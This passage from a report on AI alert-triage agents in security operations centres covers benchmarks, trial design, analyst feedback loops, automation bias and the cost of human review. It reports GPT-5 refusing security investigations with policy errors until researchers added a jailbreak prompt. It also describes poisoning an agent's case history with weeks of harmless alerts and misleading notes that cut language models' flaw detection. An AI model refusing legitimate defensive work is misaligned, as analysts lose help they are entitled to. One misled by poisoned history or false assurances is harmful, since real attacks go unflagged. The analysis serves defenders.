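The same benchmark had 25 longer investigations with 229 questions. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, correctly answered about 82 percent of the questions in an average investigation, but it answered every question correctly in only eight of the 25, and GPT-5 did so in five. An agent that sorts alerts well may still explain an attack badly. GPT-5 also raised policy-violation errors on some scenarios until Jajodia and colleagues added a "jailbreak" prompt to get around its restrictions. A SOC testing a commercial product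 would want to know how often it refuses to investigate. Newer models may answer more accurately and refuse less often.

The five common agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested did much worse, missing at least 40.4 percent of attack alerts. Those agents used an older model, GPT-4.1, and had to search for the evidence themselves, whereas Jajodia and colleagues supplied the relevant recording. Either difference could explain part of the gap. The agent's design also matters a great deal. With the cautious AIDA design, a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5 9B, had an F1 score of 0.952, almost as high as GPT-4.1's 0.958 with the same design. A model's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how well a product that uses the model will perform.

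Small tests can mislead even more. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) compares a language model agent with fixed rules on six synthetic alerts. The agent scored perfectly, while the rules had a recall of 0.75, so four of the six alerts must have been malicious and the rules missed one. The survey takes this as a sign that such agents can reduce missed detections. But the agent caught only one more malicious alert than the rules did, and finding four out of four is compatible with a true recall of 47 percent.

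Results can also vary from one organization to another. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested simple ways of ranking alerts on eight datasets from five environments. They measured the chance that a real attack alert ranks above a false one, which is 50 percent for a random order. Ranking by severity averaged 72 percent with a standard deviation of 21 points, so on some datasets it was probably little better than random. The best combination of rules averaged 92 percent with a standard deviation of 9 points. Companies had reported great success with this kind of ranking, but Uetz and colleagues warn that nobody knew whether it would work as well elsewhere. They tested fixed rules, and a language model agent may vary more or less, but their results are a good reason to distrust a figure from a single site.

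Benchmarks are most useful for choosing agents for a trial. An agent that misses 40 percent of attacks in a public test probably isn't worth two weeks of analysts' time. One that finds 96 percent is worth a trial, but the benchmark can't show whether it will recognize that an invoice comes from a supplier the company has dropped.

### When the evidence expires

A trial tests one version of the agent on the cases of one period, and the vendor may later update the model. Canale's simulation suggests how much an update can change the agent's verdicts. A small triage model closed 36 percent of the attack alerts of types it hadn't seen in training. After Canale trained it further with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards correct answers, it closed between 43 and 86 percent of them across six runs. A second round of ordinary training on examples lowered the figure to 13 percent. All these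 versions came from the same starting model, but a trial of one would have been a poor guide to the others.

An agent's accuracy on phishing emails is little evidence of how well it will judge a new alert type, such as a password attack. Changes in the business can also make earlier results less reliable. If the company moves to a new payroll provider, the agent may flag every genuine payslip or, worse, accept a fake one that appears to come from the old provider. Canale found a similar problem in a classifier that judges program files by their raw bytes. In ordinary tests, it detected 99.9 percent of malware while flagging one harmless file in 1,000. When Canale trained it without any harmless software built with one common set of Microsoft tools, it gave 18 percent of those harmless files a malware score above 0.999. Attackers also adapt their messages to whatever gets through.

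Not every change calls for a new trial. In Canale's simulation, the ranking of the detection systems held up under changes such as reorganizations and product launches. But the SOC should decide in advance which events will send the agent back to an earlier stage. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* names two of them, a rise in unsupported actions and a change in the coverage of the data the system receives. The system should then return to shadow mode until it has passed its tests again. The survey also recommends watching how often people override the system and how often it meets cases outside the approved types. For a triage agent, reasonable rules might look like this:

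| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model | Replay the stored trial cases, then run silently on new ones |
| The SOC adds an alert type | The whole trial, for that type only |
| A data source changes or stops working | Silent running for the alert types that depend on it |
| The company changes a supplier, system or procedure | Review of every verdict on the affected messages |
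| Somebody discovers a threat that the agent closed | A search of similar closed cases, then a new sample |

A SOC that has kept 59 malicious emails and a few hundred harmless ones from its trial can first test an updated agent on those, in a day, if the product allows it. If the new version misses several threats that the old one found, it should go back to silent running. If it finds them all, this shows only that the update did not make the agent worse at detecting old attacks.

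Smaller SOCs have a problem that better statistics can't solve. With 100 reports a month, it takes five months to support a claim of 95 percent recall, and the vendor may well have changed the model by then. Such a SOC could rely on evidence from a monitoring provider that pools cases from many customers, though pooled cases won't show what information the agent lacks about the SOC's own company. It could also settle for a weaker claim, such as 90 percent recall, or keep reviewing every benign verdict. With 88 benign verdicts a month at ten minutes each, full review takes about 15 hours a month, so a SOC too small to finish a trial can often review them all instead.

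## How analyst feedback changes the agent and its accuracy figures

When an analyst overrules a triage agent, some products use the correction to change how the agent handles similar cases later. SOCs also compare analysts' decisions with the agent's verdicts to estimate how often the agent is right. Both uses can produce errors if the analyst is mistaken or has accepted the agent's verdict without checking it.

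### From a correction to a lesson

Suppose Microsoft's agent closes a reported email as harmless, but an analyst reopens the case and recognizes phishing. According to Microsoft's documentation, the analyst selects "Change classification," chooses True Positive and writes a reason. If the analyst saves the correction at this point, Defender records it for auditing, but it doesn't affect the agent's later verdicts.

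To teach the agent, the analyst has to select a separate option and ask for an evaluation of the feedback. The agent rewrites the analyst's reason as a general instruction, which Microsoft calls a lesson, and shows the analyst a preview. If the lesson matches what the analyst meant, the analyst saves it to the agent's memory. When a similar email arrives, the agent uses the lesson as supporting evidence for its verdict.

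Keeping the two steps separate is sensible, because a correction can be right for one email and still make a bad rule. Under the documented procedure, the agent learns nothing from many interactions. At its launch, cristinadagamah wrote that it becomes more accurate "with every interaction," but the post has no measurements of how much it improves from the interactions it does learn from.

One good example in Microsoft's advice on writing feedback says that emails offering shared documents should come only from Contoso.com, the organization's authorized provider (Contoso is a fictional company). The agent can check a sender against that rule. A bad example says that an email is legitimate if its subject has "a positive natural sentiment." Many phishing emails announce a bonus or a prize, so this lesson would help them get past the agent. The preview lets the analyst check a lesson's wording,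 but the analyst still has to guess which other emails it will affect.

Before the analyst saves a lesson, the system also checks that the feedback is relevant to the email and doesn't conflict with earlier feedback on a similar one. If there is a conflict, the analyst can rewrite the new feedback or have the old lesson rejected. Anyone with at least the agent's own permissions can teach a lesson, but only a Security Administrator can reject one. An analyst who finds a bad lesson may have to wait for an administrator, and the agent keeps using the lesson in the meantime. The check doesn't determine which of two conflicting lessons is right, so if the earlier one is wrong, the system will flag the correct one.

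In May 2026, the documentation limited feedback to email and collaboration alerts. Microsoft has since extended triage to most of a typical Defender queue, and it is unclear whether feedback now covers the additional alerts.

### How Elastic's agents use past cases

Elastic gives its agents the case history instead of a list of lessons. When a detection rule raises an alert, a workflow looks up the same rule's alerts from the past 30 days that analysts handled in now-closed cases. According to Elastic, the history includes the analyst's closure reason and notes, along with the AI's verdict and stated confidence.

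Three agents then work in sequence. The first looks for patterns in the history, such as a user or computer that keeps appearing, or a kind of case where the AI verdict is often wrong. It is instructed to treat the analyst's closure reason as the truth. The second agent uses these patterns to investigate the new alert and reach a verdict, and the third writes a summary for the analysts. In one example from Elastic, the first agent found that earlier verdicts on a rule had been too severe.

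Elastic gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. That history should influence the verdict. Suppose the agent finds evidence that is ten times as likely in an attack as in harmless activity. If attacks and harmless alerts were equally common, the chance of an attack would be 91 percent. On Elastic's rule, where two alerts in 50 are attacks, it is 29 percent. An agent that has to choose one of two labels would reasonably call this alert benign, but 29 percent is far above any of the review thresholds calculated earlier. The SOC would take a large risk if it closed the case because of the label, which doesn't show that probability.

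The past cases were only part of what changed before Elastic's agreement rate rose from about 60 percent to 92 percent. Elastic didn't switch models, but at the same time it gave the agents investigation guides, in which the engineers who write each detection rule explain how to triage its alerts. It also gave them staff data from Workday, a human resources system, showing whether a user had joined in the past 90 days, would leave in the next 90, or worked in a higher-risk department. Any of these additions could have produced much of the rise, so it's impossible to tell from the figures how much the past cases contributed.

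### Why agreement is not accuracy

Elastic calls its 92 percent "accuracy," but it measures agreement. The two can differ a great deal when analysts see the verdict before they decide. If a is the share of verdicts that are right, r the share of right verdicts that analysts accept, and w the share of wrong verdicts that they accept, then

agreement = a × r + (1 − a) × w

Suppose an agent is right in 80 percent of cases. If analysts accept 90 percent of its right verdicts and 20 percent of its wrong ones, they agree with it in 76 percent of cases. If they come to trust the agent more and accept 97 percent of its right verdicts and 60 percent of its wrong ones, agreement rises to 90 percent, even though the agent is still right in only 80 percent of cases. The table shows the difference for 1,000 cases with two possible verdicts.

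| | Skeptical analysts | Trusting analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted, of 800 | 720 | 776 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, of 200 | 40 | 120 |
| Agreement | 76% | 90% |
| Cases that end with the wrong decision | 120 | 144 |

The trusting analysts overrule fewer correct verdicts, but they accept three times as many wrong ones. As a result, more cases end with the wrong decision, even though the agreement rate is much higher.

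Elastic's analysts seem to have changed how they worked. When agreement was about 60 percent, they had stopped reading the AI summaries, so their decisions were presumably almost independent of the agent's. Once the verdicts improved, they began to double-check the summary and close the case right away.

Elastic's gain may still be real despite this possible distortion. If the agent had stayed at 60 percent accuracy, analysts would have had to accept every right verdict and 80 percent of the wrong ones to reach 92 percent agreement. In Microsoft's experiment, analysts who saw the verdicts accepted only about half of the wrong ones. If Elastic's analysts do the same and accept every right verdict, 92 percent agreement means that the agent is right in 84 percent of cases, and most of the improvement is real. But nobody has measured how often Elastic's analysts accept wrong verdicts, and they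 may be more trusting than Microsoft's participants, who knew that the agent made mistakes.

Elastic's "Close Case: AI Correct" button assigns a case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes, and tags and closes the case. Before Elastic added the button, analysts had to pick a closure reason, which required at least a moment's thought about the case. Elastic added it after making the other changes, so it can't explain the original improvement. However, Elastic doesn't say whether the 92 percent includes cases that analysts closed with the button.

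Those notes may then return to the agents as evidence. In its instructions to the first agent, Elastic describes the closure notes as written by an analyst and says to treat them, too, as the truth. If the button fills them in from the AI summary, the agent will later mistake its own conclusion for an analyst's independent finding. An analyst who closes a case in a hurry could so influence verdicts on alerts from the same rule for a month.

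### How feedback introduces errors

Lessons drawn from analysts' corrections can be unreliable, especially when the agent is already accurate. In the illustrative batch of 1,000 reported emails, the agent is right on 952 and wrong on 48. Suppose careful analysts review every verdict, correct half of the wrong ones and overrule only 2 percent of the right ones. They make 24 good corrections and 19 bad ones, so if every correction becomes a lesson, 44 percent of the lessons will be based on an analyst's mistake.

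At the error rates in Microsoft's experiment, about half of the corrections to "malicious" verdicts would be wrong, and each wrong correction would teach the agent to treat a kind of real threat as harmless. A second person should therefore confirm a correction before the agent learns from it, particularly if it would make the agent close more cases.

A correct verdict on one email can also lead to a lesson that covers too many others. Microsoft warns that broad generalizations, such as calling all mass internal emails with attachments phishing, may produce too many malicious verdicts. Even one of its good examples is rather broad, treating any email whose subject requests a billing transaction as phishing. That may suit a company that bans such requests, but elsewhere it would flag emails from real suppliers.

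Analysts would at least notice those false alarms. Lessons that teach the agent to treat too much as harmless are more dangerous, because the agent then closes the cases that would reveal the problem. Suppose an analyst, tired of false alarms about a business partner's documents, teaches the agent that such documents are harmless. In the illustrative batch, this might remove 12 of the 24 false alarms and cause the agent to miss three more threats. Its accuracy would rise from 95.2 to 96.1 percent, but at the costs assumed earlier, the SOC would save $360 on false alarms and lose $15,000 on the extra missed threats.

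Detailed feedback can have the same effect. In a post about its agent's memory, Stellar Cyber recommends explaining, for example, that PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, is automating patches on a particular computer. This is much more useful than a bare "false positive," but attackers use PowerShell too, and one who takes over that computer would benefit from the explanation. A safer explanation would also name the script and the account that normally runs it.

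Vendors can limit the damage from bad corrections by restricting which alerts each correction affects. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure IRM Alert Triage Agent* describes another of the company's agents, which sorts alerts about possible threats from employees. The agent applies an analyst's correction only to later alerts about the same user under the same policy. A bad correction can't affect alerts about other employees, but analysts may have to repeat a good one for each user and policy.

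In principle, attackers could also exploit the case history. Elastic gives its pattern-finding agent no tools, so text planted in an alert can't make it run queries. But an attacker who already has access to a computer could set off the same rule with harmless activity for several weeks. The analysts would correctly close each case, so by the time of the real attack, the agents would have weeks of history in which that alert was harmless.

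### No feedback on cases nobody opens

A SOC that lets its agent close cases it labels benign gets few corrections on missed threats, because analysts rarely see those cases. Nearly every accurate lesson analysts save will come from a case where the agent overestimated the threat. Over months, this will probably make the agent more likely to label emails harmless.

The SOC's figures could then improve even as the agent starts to miss more threats. With fewer false alarms, analysts would change a smaller share of the verdicts they review. Someone who saw only this falling override rate might conclude that the agent had become more accurate and needed less review.

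Elastic's history has a similar gap, because it includes only alerts attached to closed cases. In a companion post about its wider system, Elastic says that simple database queries close obvious false positives, and a first AI agent closes others when its confidence is high. Neither step opens a case, so a real attack closed by mistake at either step never enters the history. A later agent can also close a case without an analyst, after a fuller investigation. Elastic doesn't say whether the history leaves out these cases. It should leave them out or at least mark them, because otherwise the agents may treat another agent's verdict as an analyst's.

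Reviewing a sample of the cases the system would close, as Sophos does, fills part of this gap. A SOC could use corrections from that sample to teach a triage agent, but it would need a separate sample to test the updated agent.

### Testing whether feedback helped

Stellar Cyber, which sells the feature it tested, has published one of the few tests of how corrections affect a triage agent. The company had several AI models judge 150 real alerts without seeing each other's verdicts, then anchored their judgments with a human expert's labels. It stored a correction for each alert its agent had originally misjudged, then reran the agent on those alerts with and without the corrections. The agent was right about 52 percent of the time with the corrections and 13 percent without them.

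The run without corrections was a good precaution. Stellar Cyber had chosen alerts that the agent got wrong, so the agent's starting score was zero. Without that run, the whole 52-point gain would have seemed to come from the corrections. But the agent got 13 percent right on a second attempt without help, so the corrections added about 39 points. Even with them, the agent still got nearly half of the alerts wrong.

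However, the test used the same alerts that had supplied the corrections, so it doesn't show whether the corrections help with new alerts. Stellar Cyber says it is still checking how far the effect extends to everyday traffic. The published result also doesn't count any right verdicts that the corrections made wrong. In the illustrative batch, fixing 39 percent of the agent's 48 mistakes would add about 19 right verdicts. If the same corrections made 2 percent of the 952 right verdicts wrong, the agent would lose about 19, which would cancel the gain.

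To find out whether feedback is working, a SOC needs labels that don't depend on the agent's verdicts. It can draw a random sample that includes closed cases and have analysts judge each case without seeing the agent's verdict. If the agent is right about 92 percent of the time, a sample of 200 is enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 4 percentage points, provided the labels are correct. At ten minutes per case, the review takes about 33 hours. The SOC won't learn much about rare missed threats from this sample. Measuring those requires the larger sets of malicious cases used in a monitored trial.

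A SOC can also measure how much showing analysts the agent's verdict inflates agreement. It could hide the verdict in a random tenth of cases until the analyst has chosen a closure reason. If analysts agree with the agent in 92 percent of cases when they see the verdict first and 80 percent when they don't, seeing it probably accounts for about 12 percentage points.

Lessons should also have expiry dates, because the facts behind them change. A lesson about a benefits provider's email address should expire when the provider's contract ends. Microsoft's documentation doesn't mention expiry dates, but the feedback page shows who submitted each lesson and when, so an administrator can find old lessons and reject them one at a time. The SOC should keep its own copy of the useful lessons, because removing the agent deletes all its feedback.

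Elastic's 30-day window automatically expires old verdicts, though a mistake can outlast it if analysts keep accepting new verdicts based on the old ones. The short window also drops rare attacks from the agents' history. If a rule catches one real attack a year, the history will contain only false positives for about 11 months of that year.

The SOC can test each new lesson by running the agent with and without it on the labeled cases from the trial. It should add cases whose verdicts the lesson should not change. To test the lesson about Contoso, for example, a SOC could use a genuine document from the provider, a fake one from a similar address, and a malicious one sent from a hijacked Contoso account. The hijacked account is the most important test, because the lesson might lead the agent to treat the correct domain as proof that an email is safe.

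Testing changes separately would also show which of them help. Elastic could rerun old alerts with the investigation guides and staff data but without the past cases, and compare the verdicts with independent labels. A SOC whose analysts save several lessons a day may not have time to test each one. It could test new lessons in a weekly batch before the agent uses them, and split up the batch only if the agent's results get worse.

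## Whether reviewing analysts catch the agent's mistakes

An analyst can read a case and still agree with a wrong verdict. The 54 percent catch rate used in the calculations above comes from a trial in which each analyst saw a single missed threat. If the true rate is half that, a $10 review is worth its cost only when the chance of a threat is above 0.74 percent, twice the earlier threshold.

All four views on review depend on how often analysts catch the agent's mistakes. Even the resolve-benign protocol needs analysts who can tell a false alarm from a real threat.

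### False alarms and false assurances

Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the system raised no alarm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission.

An analyst who isolates a healthy server because of a false alarm makes an error of commission. Accepting a wrong benign verdict is harder to classify, because the analyst follows explicit advice but the result is the same as if no alarm had sounded. A false assurance may be more persuasive than a false alarm, since 46 percent of the analysts who saw the verdicts in Microsoft's phishing trial overlooked the threat the AI had missed, compared with 17 percent of those without AI.

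### Mistakes that are visible on the screen

How many mistakes reviewers catch depends heavily on what they need to know to spot them. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online crowdworkers checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables and accepted or rejected a suggested value for each. The screen attributed these values to an AI, but the researchers had written them. The researchers scored participants' answers on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

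Participants caught 82 percent of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as a wrong digit, and about 77 percent of those where the value came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. The agent's mistakes on reported emails probably vary in the same way. An analyst can see a misspelled sender address in the email but can't tell from an invoice that the company dropped the supplier last year. A SOC that measures only an overall catch rate could easily miss this difference.

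Half of the participants also had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was no lower. Overall accuracy is a poor measure for a SOC, where missing a threat does far more harm than raising a false alarm. In a SOC, too, rejecting a benign verdict usually creates work, because someone then has to investigate. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct them. Similarly, an analyst could reject a benign verdict with one click and pass the case to a colleague.

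Participants who disliked AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. They were more accurate overall because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. In a queue where 97 percent of benign verdicts are right, the same suspicion would produce many more false alarms for each threat caught. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. A supervisor could not have found the mistakes by looking for hasty answers, since participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they got it right or wrong.

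As in triage, participants compared an AI's claim with a document. However, they were not specialists, nobody was trying to deceive them, and errors were common. The experiment also had no group without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many of the mistakes participants would have made anyway.

### When people give up a correct answer

Kahn and colleagues examined whether future army officers resist wrong advice better than civilians. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from an earlier survey in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

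In the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9 percent. When the advice was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

Cadets also did better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice rounds compared with the public's 52 percent, but the gap in switching remained after adjusting for this. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but so may the academy's selection of students or the three years between the two surveys. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. Judging by the number of trials, this figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer, so it probably overstates distrust of the advice.

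People may have missed more of the AI's errors than the low switching rates suggest. A participant who began with the wrong answer and then received wrong advice that agreed with it had no reason to switch, so the experiment didn't count this as automation bias. In a SOC, the same error would still be a missed threat. Comparing an aircraft with a list of features is a little like checking an email for signs of phishing, but analysts usually have minutes and can look things up. The experiment didn't test errors of omission.

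Specialists also give up correct answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system that was accurate on about half of the images. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

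In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or 7 percent, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to its wrong answer. In another 29, the AI led an expert to correct a wrong answer. The 7 percent is a share of all aided estimates, not only those where the AI was wrong, so it doesn't show how often the experts caught the AI's errors. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may also be ordinary inconsistency.

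Judged by the 25 percent cutoff, the AI's advice introduced more errors than it corrected, yet the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentage on average when they had it. A triage agent could similarly improve most assessments a little while leading to the wrong verdict in a few borderline cases.

The experts made half of their estimates under a ten-second countdown. They gave up a correct answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the answers they switched to were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 without it. More experienced experts relied less on the AI. The participants and the AI's errors were more realistic than in the other two studies, but estimating cells by eye is unlike triage, where an analyst in doubt can phone the supplier.

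### Experts doing their own work

Analysts who defend their own company may do better than people recruited for an experiment. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it had experts doing tasks from their own jobs. Three studies with similar conditions did find the bias, but the evidence was much weaker. The rest mostly used crowdworkers, or gave experts tasks unrelated to their work. (The survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, so the counts are approximate.)

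Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had too little at stake to check the AI properly. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in their tasks. Many of those that found the bias asked people to make predictions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, which is harder than judging an existing email. Studies of specialists also tend to be small, so they can easily miss a moderate bias.

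First-line analysts fall between the two groups. They know more about attacks than crowdworkers do, but many are inexperienced, and long queues give them reason to hurry too. The survey also found that people depend on AI most when a case is ambiguous or its evidence conflicts. Triage agents are probably wrong most often in those cases.

### Why rare threats are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have documented it in tasks such as reading X-rays and screening baggage. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10 percent were cancerous, students missed 51.1 percent of them, even though they knew the proportion. When more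 of the images were cancerous, students missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms.

This pattern suggests that people demand stronger evidence when they expect fewer targets. That is partly reasonable because, as the example of Elastic's rule showed, the same evidence is less likely to indicate an attack when attacks are rare. But an analyst who closes every case that is probably harmless will close many that are worth investigating.

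The effect also appears with email. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which 30 students, after a short training session, handled 300 emails and could report suspicious ones. The students didn't know how many were malicious. They detected attacks less reliably when 1 percent of the emails were malicious than when 5 or 20 percent were. At 1 percent, 300 emails contain only three attacks, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

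A triage agent makes threats rarer among the benign verdicts because it removes the malicious cases it recognizes. In the illustrative batch, 11.8 percent of incoming reports are malicious, but only 2.7 percent of the benign verdicts are wrong. In Microsoft's trial, 5 percent of the benign verdicts were wrong. Analysts in a working SOC would usually see a smaller share of threats than in the trial, so 54 percent may be too optimistic.

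The effect grows as the agent improves. With 95 percent recall, it would miss about six of the 118 malicious emails, and only 0.7 percent of its benign verdicts would be wrong. Reviewers might then catch very few of the six. Even if they caught none, the SOC would be safer than with an agent that has 80 percent recall, because reviewers who catch 54 percent of that agent's missed threats still leave 11 undetected.

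### What the remedies cost in time

Reviewing the 882 benign verdicts would take about 27 hours at the pace of the analysts in Microsoft's trial who saw the agent's verdicts. The table shows the estimated analyst time that four remedies would add. It leaves out the time spent investigating extra false alarms, which can be larger than the time shown.

| Remedy | Extra hours for 882 verdicts | Assumption |
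|---|---|---|
| Hide the verdict until the analyst decides | 8 | Analysts work at the pace of the group without AI |
| Check the main evidence at its source | 7 | 30 seconds more per case |
| Add test cases with known answers | 3 | One case in ten is a test |
| Have a second analyst read every case | 27 | Same pace as the first |

### Hiding the verdict until the analyst has decided

If analysts record a decision before they see the agent's verdict, the verdict can't influence their first reading of the evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research in which this kind of delay reduced over-reliance on AI. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude from earlier studies that it can also make decisions more accurate.

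At the rates in Microsoft's trial, analysts working without the verdict would flag about 320 of the 882 cases, including 20 real threats. After seeing the agent's verdict and reasons, they could withdraw their flags on many of the 300 false alarms, but they would probably withdraw some on real threats too. If they withdrew a fifth of the 20 correct flags, they would still catch 16 threats, compared with 13 for analysts who saw the verdict from the start. Reconsidering each flagged case for even one minute would add more than five hours to the eight in the table.

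People who decide before seeing the AI's answer can still be swayed by it. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, experts gave the AI's number nearly as much weight in their final estimates as their own earlier one. They had made their own estimates two weeks before, and people may be less willing to abandon a judgment they made a minute ago. A SOC should record the analyst's first decision and could ask a colleague to approve any change from malicious to benign. The record would also show how often the agent's verdict leads analysts to abandon a correct answer.

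### When explanations help

An explanation can help an analyst find a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. Liu and Gao cite research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which explanations reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. Whether an explanation helps depends on how much work it saves an analyst checking the answer.

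If the agent calls the dropped supplier's invoice benign because it "matches routine correspondence from a known partner," the analyst must either trust that explanation or redo the investigation. If the agent instead links to the supplier's entry in the purchasing system, the analyst can open it and see within seconds that the account is closed. The analyst can then catch the mistake without judging the agent's reasoning or already knowing that the supplier was dropped.

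Explanations also affect where analysts look. Ziadeh and Knoche warn that people who tire while searching text or images may look only at what the AI has highlighted. If the important clue is elsewhere, the agent's list of evidence could make the analyst less likely to find it. The agent should therefore also list what it didn't check and which searches returned nothing.

Different analysts need different explanations. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, experts often judge a case from the raw data and care more about how the system works in general, whereas novices want unfamiliar concepts explained. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding increased misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. New analysts may therefore be the most easily persuaded by a fluent summary.

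There is little evidence on explanations in phishing triage itself. The analysts who saw verdicts in Microsoft's trial could also read the explanations, so we can't tell from the trial whether the verdicts or the explanations persuaded them. If checking sources takes 30 seconds per case, it costs about $440 per batch at the assumed $60 an hour. At $5,000 per missed threat, checking would pay for itself by catching one more threat in every 11 batches.

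### Seeding test cases

A SOC can measure its catch rate by giving analysts test cases with known answers. These cases can also raise the catch rate, because analysts see threats more often.

Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a crowdsourcing platform for labeling medical images. One in three of the blood-cell images was a test image, and participants learned the right answer immediately after each one. The rest were unlabeled, and a fifth of those were cancerous. When a fifth of the test images were cancerous too, participants missed roughly 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells among the unlabeled images. When half of the test images were cancerous, participants missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Both groups received feedback, so the difference came from how often they saw cancerous cells.

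The participants saw no AI verdicts, and test cases made up a third of their work. Matching that proportion would add 441 test cases to the 882 benign verdicts and take more than 13 hours. If one case in ten is a test and half of the tests are malicious, the SOC adds 98 cases, and the share of malicious cases rises from 2.7 to about 7 percent. Whether that is enough to change analysts' behavior is unknown.

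Even the smaller number of tests could create extra work beyond the tests themselves. If they made analysts more likely to call emails malicious, and analysts wrongly flagged another 5 percent of the harmless ones, that would add 43 false alarms. At 30 minutes each, Microsoft's upper figure, those would take more than 21 hours, seven times as long as the tests.

To measure how often analysts catch the agent's mistakes, each malicious test case should carry a benign verdict and an explanation like the agent's own. The best test cases are old threats that the agent missed, because threats it caught may be easier for people to catch too. With 49 malicious tests, the SOC could estimate a catch rate near 50 percent to within about 14 percentage points. The rate on real cases may be lower, because the tests make threats more common. The SOC also has to keep test cases out of its response systems,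 or someone could block a real partner's domain because of a test.

### Adding a second reader

A second analyst can catch what the first one overlooked if the two don't make the same mistakes. If each analyst independently catches 54 percent of the missed threats and a flag from either is enough, together they catch 79 percent, or about 19 of 24. The second analyst would also add about 100 false alarms. Including 30 minutes for each of those, the second reading takes about 13 hours, or $790 of analyst time, per additional threat caught. That is well below the assumed $5,000. But two analysts who see the same label and both expect the email to be harmless won't be fully independent, so the real gain will be smaller.

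A majority vote is a poor way to combine their answers when threats are rare. If each reader has a probability p of recognizing a threat, a majority of three independent readers recognizes it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If analysts judge independently and each has less than an even chance of catching a mistake, a majority vote is less likely to catch it than a single analyst is. In the experiment with 10 percent cancerous cells, the average student missed slightly more than half of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. A SOC can avoid this problem by sending the case onward whenever either analyst is suspicious.

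Asking readers for a probability lets them express doubt, which a yes-or-no answer hides. In the field experiment where 20 percent of the test images were cancerous, the majority of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28 percent of cancerous cells. When Epping and colleagues recalibrated nine people's stated probabilities, averaged them and recalibrated the average, the group missed only about 9 percent, with false alarms around 3 percent. The improvement depended on recalibrating the average. Recalibrating each person's answers alone raised the individual miss rate to nearly 60 percent, and averaging those answers still left it at about 55 percent. Nine readings of all 882 verdicts would take about 240 hours, so this method is realistic only for a few very important cases.

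An AI system could do the second reading without using analysts' time, but it may accept false assurances just as people do. Liu and Gao had language models look for security flaws in 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, and added invented notes from an analysis tool to some of them. When a note falsely listed a missing safety check as present, the models' detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

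Instructions to be skeptical didn't reliably solve the problem. Checking each note separately against the code, then showing the model which notes were wrong, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when it received false assurances. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. Auditing code differs from triaging alerts, but a SOC could apply the method by having the second system separately check each factual claim behind a benign verdict. For the invoice, that system would have to look up the supplier in the purchasing system before reading the first agent's conclusion.

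## How review rates change as trust in the agent grows

Analysts who have agreed with an agent for months will probably check it less. This saves time at little risk if the agent has become more reliable, but if analysts have only got used to agreeing, the SOC loses protection without noticing. Finding out which happens more often would require monthly figures from a working triage agent for the review rate (the share of verdicts that analysts examine) and the override rate (the share of examined verdicts that they change). No SOC or vendor seems to have published these figures.

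Some SOCs could probably show how agreement between analysts and AI agents has changed. Elastic has a dashboard that compares analysts' closure reasons with the AI verdicts and tracks wrong verdicts over time, but it has published only two agreement rates, 60 percent at the start and 92 percent later. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a vendor's survey, covers only one point in time, so it can't show a trend. Among AI users, 30 percent said that verdicts match an experienced analyst's conclusion at least 90 percent of the time, 44 percent said 70 to 89 percent, and 4 percent said they don't measure agreement.

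### What users of a coding agent did

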